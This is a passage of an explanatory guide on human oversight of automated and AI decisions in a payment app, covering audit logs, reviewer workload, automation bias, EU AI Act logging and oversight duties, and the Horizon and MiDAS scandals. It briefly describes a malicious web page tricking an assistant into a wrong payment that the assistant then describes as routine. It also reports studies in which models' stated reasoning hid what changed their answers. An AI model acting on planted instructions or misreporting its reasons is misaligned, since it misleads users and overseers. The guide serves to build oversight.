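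The confirmation should preview exactly what will happen, such as "Pay £600 to a new seller. You cannot cancel this payment." A button that only says "Continue" gives the joiner nothing to check. The app should build the preview from the transaction itself, because the assistant's description may contain the same error as its action. A malicious web page might also have tricked the assistant into paying the wrong person and describing the payment as routine.

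The company can often make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. It can keep deleted records for 30 days, wait a minute before sending a message, and prefer sellers who accept returns. These measures also protect users who approve without reading, as long as they notice the mistake in time.

Spending limits restrict losses even if nobody notices an error. They need to cover the total as well as each payment, because an assistant with a £100 limit per payment could repeat a faulty order ten times and spend £1,000. Consumer Reports proposes that companies tell users the limits on the value, frequency and reversibility of what an assistant may do. Open-ended permissions would expire unless the user renewed them, and the assistant could not expand its own permissions by guessing what the user wants. Users could also see its recent actions and pause it without losing their account.

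Consumer Reports also proposes that a human review actions above set levels of value or irreversibility, either before or immediately after they are taken. If a payment is irreversible, only a review beforehand can prevent the loss. The organisation would also stop such actions while the system is unstable or behaving abnormally, when a user's earlier permission is a poor guide to what the assistant will do.

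The joiner's approval protects her better than it protects other people. If the assistant wrongly prepares payment demands for 50 of her clients, she may approve the batch after reading only the first, and the clients have no chance to refuse. The app should show her the number of recipients and the total amount, flag any client who has already paid, and send a few demands before the rest.

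## What to record in the audit log

The audit log should show what information the system had, what result it produced, what action the company took and who could have stopped it, so that nobody has to rely on an engineer's memory. For example, the joiner complains that the payment app should not have locked her account three weeks earlier. The employee who handles her complaint was not on duty when the account was locked, and the company has since updated its fraud model, so the employee needs the log to work out what happened.

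Each decision needs its own entry, or decision record, and the detail in it should depend on the consequence level.

| What to record | Suggested label | Account lock |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | The transaction, which the app keeps anyway | Each fact the system used, where it came from and when |
| Versions | The model | The model and the rules |
| Score and threshold | Not needed | Both |
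| Verification results | Not needed | Every check, including any that failed or got no answer |
| Action and expiry | The suggestion | What the lock stopped, when it began and when it ends |
| Reviewer and reasons | The user's own choice | Who could end the lock, what they looked at and why they kept or ended it |
| Notice | Not needed | What the company told her, when and through which channel |
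| Appeal and outcome | Her correction, if any | Her argument and evidence, the result and the date |

The lock record has to contain the facts as they stood at the time. A link to the customer's file is not enough, because someone may correct the file later and the record would no longer explain the lock. The company should also record any step that did not happen, such as a review, because a blank reviewer field could mean either that nobody reviewed the lock or that the reviewer forgot to fill it in.

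*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, includes a record of every case in which an employee overrides the system. The payment company should also record the cases in which employees agree with the system. It learned from those records that its refund employees rarely opened the attachments.

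### A blocked payment and a complaint

Suppose the app holds the joiner's £600 payment to the timber merchant and creates this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Payment hold 20417, 14 October 2026, 10:14 |
| Inputs and sources | New recipient (payment history); phone first used today (device register); customer for 0 days (device register) |
| Versions | Fraud model 7.3, hold rules 12 |
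| Score and threshold | 22%; hold above 4.8% |
| Verification | Recipient's bank: name matches. Text message: not used, because the phone is new |
| Action and expiry | Hold on this payment only, until 10:14 on 15 October |
| Notice | Email at 10:15, with the reason "unusual payment" and a link to object |
| Reviewer | Employee 31, able to release the payment, 11:40. Opened the score and inputs, but not the customer file. Kept the hold: "new customer, new recipient" |
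| Appeal | 12:05: "I have been with you for four years" |
| Outcome | Employee 12 released the payment at 12:31 |

Employee 12 can check the joiner's objection against the third input. The customer file shows that she joined in 2022, so "0 days" is wrong. The source shows that the system counted from the day her new phone appeared in the device register. When the employee reruns model 7.3 with the correct date, the score falls to 3%, below the threshold. The company can tell her that it held her payment because of its own mistake, and that the first reviewer repeated the mistake without opening her file.

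The employee can then search for other holds whose start date came from the device register. If there are 212 and only nine of those customers complained, the company can use the log to find 203 people it would otherwise have missed. If the log had recorded only the score and the threshold, Employee 12 would have seen only that the score of 22% was above the threshold of 4.8%, and might well have kept the hold.

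### What language models add

A conventional fraud model turns a fixed list of facts into a score. A language model works from text, and small changes in wording can change its answer. It may also search for documents and use other software. If the payment company uses a language model to recommend refund decisions, the company needs to record several more things.

- **The prompt** is everything the company and the customer gave the model, including the company's standing instructions.
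- **Retrieved documents** are the texts the system looked up for the model. The log needs the version it used, because the refund policy may have changed since.
- **Tool calls** are the model's requests to other software, such as a parcel tracker. The log needs both the request and the reply.
- **The model version** should be exact, along with settings such as the amount of randomness. A supplier may use one product name for several successive models.

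Suppose the model recommends refusing the joiner's claim, saying that her timber arrived. The logged tool call shows that the model looked up order 5581, but her order was 5518. Without that entry, an employee would see only a confident statement that the merchant had delivered the timber.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what AI agents do, distinguishes information that influenced an output from evidence that supports it. The parcel tracker's reply influenced the refusal but was not evidence about the joiner's order. A list of the documents the model consulted would not reveal this mistake, so a reviewer needs to see the material itself.

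The company also has to record changes to the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which model and instructions were live at the time, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies that information is spread over configuration files, test records and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exceptions in the same log as the technical events, with the name of the person responsible and their reasons. If a supplier runs the model and won't share its records, it can provide a signed reference to them, which an auditor can later check.

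### Why a model's explanation may not be the real reason

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A company could store this text as the reason for a decision, but the text may leave out what changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers examined a model's internal workings as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

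*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. It added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on which of the 12 models was tested. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that keeps only the final answers may therefore discard the text more likely to show what influenced them.

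Exam hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem. The results also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to real decisions. They gave seven models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts.

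Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Newer models may behave differently, but a company would have to test its own model to find out.

The company should keep the model's stated reasoning as one of its outputs, because it can expose obvious errors such as a misread date. To find out what caused a decision, the company should run the same version many times with the original prompt and many times with one input changed, because answers can vary from run to run. Suppose the model recommends refusing the joiner's claim in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 30 of 100 after the company removes the sentence about her new phone. That sentence affected the recommendation, whether or not the model mentioned it. The company can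 run this test only if the log contains the whole prompt and the supplier still offers that version, so it should not wait years to do so.

### Logging duties in the EU and the UK

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). These purposes concern the system's general behaviour, so a log could serve them without containing enough detail to settle one customer's complaint.

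Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. This supports recording the reviewer's role as carefully as the model's.

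Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

These duties will probably not cover the app's payment block or account lock when they start, because fraud detection is not on the high-risk list. UK data protection law is more likely to apply. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, advises organisations to use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. It also advises them to record how a person reviewed a challenged decision, and to give that reviewer all the relevant data and original facts.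 A log that met only the general wording of Article 12 might not contain those facts.

### How long to keep the records

A detailed log also puts the customer at risk, because it may contain her payments, location and messages, which would be valuable to a thief. Under the data minimisation principle in UK and EU law, an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

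The company can leave a lot out without weakening the record. For example, it can store the result of an identity check and the checking firm's reference number instead of a copy of her passport. But it should keep the facts that produced the score, because nobody could have found the joiner's mistake without the entry "customer for 0 days".

Six months is too short a time to keep the full record of a serious decision. If the company gives customers six months to appeal and then takes the maximum three months the ICO allows for answering a complex challenge, it needs the record for at least nine months. Customers may also sue for breach of contract, and in England and Wales the Limitation Act 1980 generally gives them six years to do so.

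Six years is a long time to keep everything within reach of every employee, so the company could keep its records in stages.

| Record | While an appeal is possible | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expense label | Does not apply; keep for a few months to measure accuracy | Delete, or keep only totals |
| Brief payment hold | Full record | Delete details that no longer matter; keep what a legal claim would need |
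| Account lock or refund refusal | Full record | Restricted archive until the time limit for legal claims has passed |

An open appeal or lawsuit should suspend deletion, as should the discovery of a fault that may have affected other people. Once the company finds the error in the joiner's start date, it should keep all 212 records until it has contacted everyone concerned, even if some are due for deletion the next day.

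### Protecting the log

A company facing a complaint has a motive to make its records look better, and so does an employee who made a careless decision. Nobody who decides cases should be able to edit the log. If an entry is wrong, an employee should add a correction and leave the original in place.

A hash chain makes secret changes easier to detect. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. The software calculates each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If someone changes the joiner's score from 22% to 62%, record 20417 no longer matches its stored hash, and the link to record 20418 breaks. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that works this way.

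Someone who controls the entire log could still alter a record and recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent records. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, since a rewritten log would not match the auditor's copy. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, so a false entry such as "Customer for 0 days" would pass every check. Even this limited protection seems uncommon in AI agents, as Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the work they surveyed.

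Employees should see only what their job requires. A complaint handler needs the joiner's whole record, while an engineer measuring error rates can usually work without her name. The EDPS recommends screens that hide sensitive data a reviewer does not strictly need.

A separate log should record who opened each customer's record, when and why. The company could use it to catch an employee who looked up a former partner's payments, and the joiner's lawyer could use it to check whether anyone opened the joiner's record before the company rejected her appeal. The people whose access it tracks must not be able to change it.

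### When only the company can read the records

The UK Post Office scandal shows how much harm a company's records can do when the people they implicate cannot check them. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most post offices, responsible for money that Horizon showed as missing from their branches.

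According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and others between 2000 and 2013, relying on data from its Horizon system to prove that the losses were real. The BBC puts the number wrongly accused at more than 900. Many lost their savings, and some lost their marriages. The inquiry's chair concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

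Subpostmasters could print reports for their own branches, but Fujitsu held the fuller transaction records and knew about many of the faults. Its employees could also alter branch data remotely. A subpostmaster who disputed the figures therefore could not fully inspect the records behind them, and might not know that someone else had changed those records.

The Horizon system was not properly tested until 555 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019 the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in their favour (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*). The ruling came 19 years after the earliest prosecutions.

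The joiner would face a small version of the same problem if the payment company refused her £600 claim by saying its records show she approved the payment. To contest this, she needs to know which phone approved it, whether any employee altered the entry and whether the company knew of faults in its approval system. If the company withholds some of these details because they would help fraudsters, it should let an independent body such as the Financial Ombudsman Service inspect them, so that she doesn't have to rely only on the company's word that its records are right.

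## Making human review before a decision effective

The employee who first reviewed the joiner's held payment had the authority to release it, but kept the hold without opening the customer file that would have exposed the mistake. For reviewers to catch such errors, a company has to decide which cases they see, how long they spend on each and what they look at first.

### Which cases a person should see

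The payment company could review every case, only the cases in the review band, or only those where the proposed outcome is adverse, such as a hold or a refusal. The table compares these choices for an app that handles 1,000,000 payments a day and flags 5,895 of them.

| Cases reviewed | Daily work at four minutes each | Errors reviewers could catch | Errors they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 66,667 hours | All of them, in theory | None, but few people could stay alert |
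| Review band | Depends on how often the model is unsure | Those in which the model was unsure | Those in which it was confident and wrong |
| Adverse outcomes | 393 hours | Wrongful actions | Missed cases |

Reviewing every payment would take about 11,000 people. That approach makes sense only for rare and serious decisions, such as closing accounts.

The review band makes the best use of reviewers' time if the model's probabilities are right, but one wrong input can lead the model to give a wrong answer a high probability. If the device register matches the joiner's phone to a stolen one by mistake, the model may put the chance of a hijacking at 99.9%, and the app will lock her account without human review. The company should therefore send every proposed lock and refusal to a person, and use the band for brief payment holds.

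If reviewers check only adverse outcomes, nobody looks for cases the model wrongly approved, so the company also needs to examine a random sample of its approvals. Sampling is a poor substitute for reviewing refusals because it finds errors only after they have taken effect, as the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out.

### Letting the AI approve but not refuse

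Under a stricter version of this design, the AI may approve a case or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar rule to software that helps allocate humanitarian aid. The software can build a queue for review but "may not reject anyone on its own". In the payment app, the refund model would pay convincing claims at once and send the rest to employees. A mistake by the model would then delay an honest claimant's £600 refund rather than deny it.

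The rule protects people less when money is limited. Nowak's software ranks households and plans within a fixed budget. If the aid covers 100 households, a family ranked 350th gets nothing, even though nobody has refused it. Reviewers have to read some files from the bottom of the list and be able to move them up. Nowak has so far trained the model only on a synthetic population, not on real decisions about aid.

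Waiting for review can also do the same damage as a refusal if an urgent payment, such as a house deposit, misses its deadline.

Approvals can do harm too. If the app approves a hijacker's request to change the phone number on an account, the owner may lose all her money. A refund to a dishonest customer may be taken from an honest merchant. The company could let the model approve refunds of up to £50 from the company's own funds, but have an employee review any claim that would take money from a merchant, whether the model recommends approving or refusing it.

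### How many reviewers the company needs

Reviewing the 5,895 flagged payments at four minutes each takes 393 hours. If an employee has six productive hours a day, the company needs about 66 people to finish in a day. Ten people could spend only 37 seconds on each payment, barely enough time to open the customer file.

Even 66 people may not be enough at busy times, because flags don't arrive evenly. If the company spreads these employees across 24 hours, about 16 are working at any moment, and they can review roughly 500 payments in two hours. If a fifth of the day's flags, or 1,179 payments, arrive between 5pm and 7pm, more than half of those customers will still be waiting at 7pm.

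Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives a similar example in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. An employee who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The AEPD concludes that such a workload generally makes supervision unfeasible, however competent the employee is.

A company with ten reviewers can examine 900 payments properly. It should choose those where review prevents the most expected harm. For the other 5,000 or so, it should either ask customers to confirm through a secure channel or let the payments go through. Reviewing every payment for 37 seconds would protect fewer customers, although it would look better in a report to a regulator.

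### What experiments show about reviewers

Reviewers with enough time may still trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

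General training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the experimenters inserted the errors themselves, so the result depends more on the physicians than on the model.

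The effect is probably weaker when experts do their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. The radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, though, so expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will avoid the bias.

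A trial with real patients also gives some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. The doctors apparently were not copying the chatbot's conclusions, but the comparison did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

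The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that reviewers can also trust a machine too little. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each picked one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

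About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that professionals who chose without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the study's generic AI discriminated against women instead, so their oversight did not cancel out the AI's bias. The study's fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

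But the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The researchers call this reluctance "algorithm aversion", and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

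The experiment was a game played for a few euros, and the professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used. A real reviewer can often find out more. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, argues that human expertise is essential in lending because people's circumstances can be too complex for a model. That argument is strongest when the reviewer can phone the applicant or ask for another document, because an employee who has only the model's inputs can add little except her own biases.

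When the company measures its reviewers' mistakes, it should include the correct AI recommendations they reject. If it counts only the AI errors they catch, a reviewer who overrides everything will appear perfect.

### Ways to help reviewers think for themselves

An employee could record a provisional decision before the screen shows the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests similar methods on language models, cites research in which this step reduced people's over-reliance on AI. The EDPS suggests the step for tasks that are not urgent. But people who already ignore good advice, as the professionals in the Commission's study did, may cling to a first answer once they have written it down. If the step adds a minute to each of the 5,895 reviews, the company needs another 16 people, so it should reserve the step for locks and refusals.

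Explanations of the model's reasoning have a mixed record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. In another experiment, described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For the joiner's payment, the screen could show "customer for 0 days" beside the date she opened her account, so that the reviewer sees the contradiction at once.

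Disagreeing with the model should take no more effort than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers, and trained staff may be more conscientious. The payment company's refund process also makes disagreeing more work, since only employees who disagree with the model have to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. The company should ask for a short reason in both cases and stop requiring approval for ordinary claims. Employees may start pasting in stock phrases, so somebody has to read a sample of the reasons.

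Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A company could put a sceptic on each team, though it would have to check that she does not reject good recommendations.

Training probably works best when it shows people the system's actual failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. The physicians' general course, by contrast, did not protect them from ChatGPT's errors. Training can also address reviewers' own prejudices. In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

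### Ben Green's critique and Article 14 of the AI Act

In 2022 Ben Green argued that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms are flawed because people generally cannot provide the oversight these laws require. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and lets its maker and the agency blame the reviewer when it fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

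Later work has mostly tried to specify what good oversight requires. The EDPS builds on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who set out four conditions: reviewers need the means to intervene, enough information, the freedom to use their own judgement, and intentions that suit the role. Laux (2023) proposed designing institutions on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased or careless, for example by rotating them, having several people decide together and publishing tests of how well they perform. These proposals improve oversight, but they do not refute Green. A company can meet all four conditions on paper and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so it has to test its reviewers.

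Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Gaudeul and colleagues call these provisions foundational but say they need more work before organisations can put them into practice. For instance, it is easy to teach people about automation bias but hard to improve their decisions by doing so. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations also monitor the combined results of the AI and its reviewers for bias, since testing the AI alone would miss the prejudices that people add.

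### The EU data protection supervisor's checklist

The EDPS checklist, published in May 2026, turns many of these ideas into specific controls. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but a private company could use most of it. It does not establish whether an institution complies with the law.

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the checklist calls for more than one reviewer, working independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly locks 10% of honest customers' accounts and leaves 10% of hijacked accounts open. If the company locks an account only when two reviewers both decide to lock it, and their mistakes are unrelated, wrongful locks fall to 1%. But missed hijackings rise to 19%, because one mistaken reviewer is enough to leave an account open.

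The company therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, which the checklist also requires. If a third reviewer with the same error rates breaks each tie, both kinds of error fall to 2.8%. The first two reviewers will disagree in 18% of cases, so at £5 a review, the second and third reviews add an average cost of £5.90 per case. For honest customers who would lose £3,000 from a lock, the lower error rate reduces the average loss by £216 each.

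These figures depend on the reviewers' independence. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, or both start from the same misleading score, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The EDPS's 2025 paper describes a sequential and a parallel version of this check. In the parallel version, neither reviewer knows the other's answer. This version suits locks better, although a sequential review makes it easier for the second reviewer to examine the first one's reasons.

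The checklist would also cap each reviewer's workload per shift, rule out other duties during reviews, and require breaks after high-stakes or upsetting decisions. For the payment company, a limit of 90 cases in a six-hour shift would preserve the four minutes per case. The limit is useful only if the company decides in advance what happens to cases beyond the 90th. Otherwise, pressure to clear the queue will eventually lead the company to drop the limit.

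Reviewers should also have the authority to pause the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. An employee who sees the same false start date on 20 accounts in a morning could then stop further locks instead of correcting each one. Formal authority may not be enough. The EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted jobseekers in Poland into categories from 2014 to 2019. Employment advisers could override it, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

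Planted test cases can keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Airport security software, for example, adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. Refund claims are harder to fake convincingly than a picture of a knife, and employees may learn to recognise the tests. If the payment company plants cases equal to 2% of its daily flags, it adds 118 reviews, or about eight hours of work, each day. The checklist allows such tests only where they would not harm the people affected by decisions or impair the reviewers' performance.

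The EDPS also says a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This advice does not suit payment flags, most of which are wrong even with a good model. But if reviewers had to reverse most of the proposed account locks, the company should fix the model or stop using it for locks.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency had people review many of its automated fraud accusations, but the reviewers often repeated the computer's mistakes. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud and could impose penalties by itself. It was not a modern AI model. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed "logic trees".

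When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules treated her silence as deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she said the mistake was unintentional. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended. The agency then demanded $7,095 from her, plus a $28,380 penalty.

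The agency later re-examined the accusations that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

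The better-known figures of 40,000 people and a 93% error rate come from earlier stages of the review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had overturned 93% of the first computer-only findings it checked (20,965 of 22,427). The agency put the number of people at about 40,000 in May 2017 and at 49,910 when it finished the review in August. In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud.

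Investigators seem to have done better than the computer alone, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so the difference may partly reflect which cases they received. An error rate of 44% is also very high for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains much of it. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that involved staff, and in 72% of those reversals the original decision had averaged a person's wages over a quarter.

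Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging her earnings over the quarter makes it look as if she earned $500 every week and hid her wages while claiming. An investigator who used the same average would reach the same wrong conclusion, however carefully they read the file. Investigators needed weekly pay records to catch the error, but employers were often slow to provide them.

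The agency's consultants recommended that an examiner review each of the system's proposed decisions. But under their plan, an examiner who disagreed with the system, like the payment company's refund employees, would have needed a manager's approval. They also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought a fraud finding was too punitive. Some of that reluctance might have protected innocent people.

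The accusations led to seized tax refunds, lost homes and bankruptcies (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, or about $6,250 each before any legal fees (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The group was small partly because it covered only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2023, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*). The agency had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017.

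Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The ban would have helped people whose fraud findings came from MiDAS alone, but not necessarily those whose investigators relied on the same averaged wages.

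## Telling people about a decision and letting them appeal

Even careful reviewers will uphold some wrongful locks, and the company then usually depends on the customer to report the mistake. She can do so only if she knows about the decision and has a way to reach the company. Patti Jo Cahoo's trouble in Michigan began with a message in an online account she had little reason to check.

### An appeal step by step

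Suppose the fraud model again misclassifies the joiner as a new customer because she has a new phone, and the payment app locks her account at 9am on a Monday. She has £850 of rent to pay that Friday.

| Step | What the company should do | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email her at once, saying what it has locked and until when | The message appears only inside the locked app |
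| Reasons | Tell her it saw a new phone and a customer record that starts today | The email mentions only "unusual activity" |
| Channel | Offer a web form and a phone number that work without logging in | Support asks her to log in first |
| New evidence | Accept the receipt for the phone and a four-year-old statement | The form has no space for an explanation |
| Fresh reviewer | Give the case to an employee who had no part in the lock | The same model looks at the same data again |
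| Deadline | Answer before Friday | Her appeal joins a queue of complaints about discounts |
| Interim access | Let her pay the rent from the locked account | Nothing works until the appeal is over |
| Reversal | Reopen the account and correct the start date | The false date triggers another lock |
| Repair | Refund late fees and retry failed payments | The company restores access and closes the case |

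Specific reasons save work for both sides. If the email gives only "unusual activity" as the reason, the joiner will probably send a copy of her passport, which proves her identity but doesn't correct the false date. If the reason given is "customer since today", she can reply in one sentence that the date is wrong.

A locked-out customer also needs to be able to read those reasons. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, upheld a ban on a user who had threatened a journalist. But it also said that, as a principle, social media companies should let people who lose an account see the reasons and appeal.

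In the same case, the official channel failed, and Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Oversight Board pointed out that a person without such contacts would have had no recourse.

Companies most easily forget the repair step, because the case looks finished once the account reopens. The log lists every payment that failed during the lock, so the company can offer to retry them. It also has to withdraw any warning it sent to other firms. Many UK financial firms share fraud reports through a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, and a report can stay there for six years. If the company leaves a mistaken report in place, the joiner may win her appeal and still be unable to open an account elsewhere.

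### How quickly the company should answer

UK data protection law gives a company up to a month to act on a challenge to an automated decision. A month is reasonable if an app has wrongly refused a new customer a £5 discount, because she only gets her £5 a few weeks late. But if the app has wrongly locked her account, a reply that takes a month comes more than three weeks after her rent was due. By then she may have borrowed the money or fallen out with her landlord, and reopening the account won't undo either.

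A month is the maximum, and the law also requires the company to act "without undue delay". An employee can check a start date in half an hour, so the company would struggle to justify taking four weeks.

Financial complaints rules are also too slow to help a customer whose rent is due on Friday. UK firms normally have 15 business days, or three weeks, to give a final response to a complaint about a payment service, and the customer can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

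US health insurers require doctors to get approval before some treatments, which is called prior authorisation. In 2025, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, had 14 days to decide a standard request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Federal rules generally count a request as urgent if waiting could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or recovery. These deadlines are for the first decision, but the same approach, with a shorter deadline for urgent cases, works for appeals.

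The payment company could ask one question on its appeal form: "Will you miss a payment for housing, food, medicine or work this week?" Some customers will exaggerate, and if most of them do, the urgent queue will be no faster than the ordinary one. The company can check many answers against the regular payments in its records.

| Decision | What a month's wait could cost | Sensible time limit |
|---|---|---|
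| Refused £5 discount | Almost nothing | One month |
| Refused £600 refund | Interest on a loan, or work she cannot start | Two weeks |
| Account lock | Missed rent, wages and bills | One day |
| Held house deposit | The house | Two hours |

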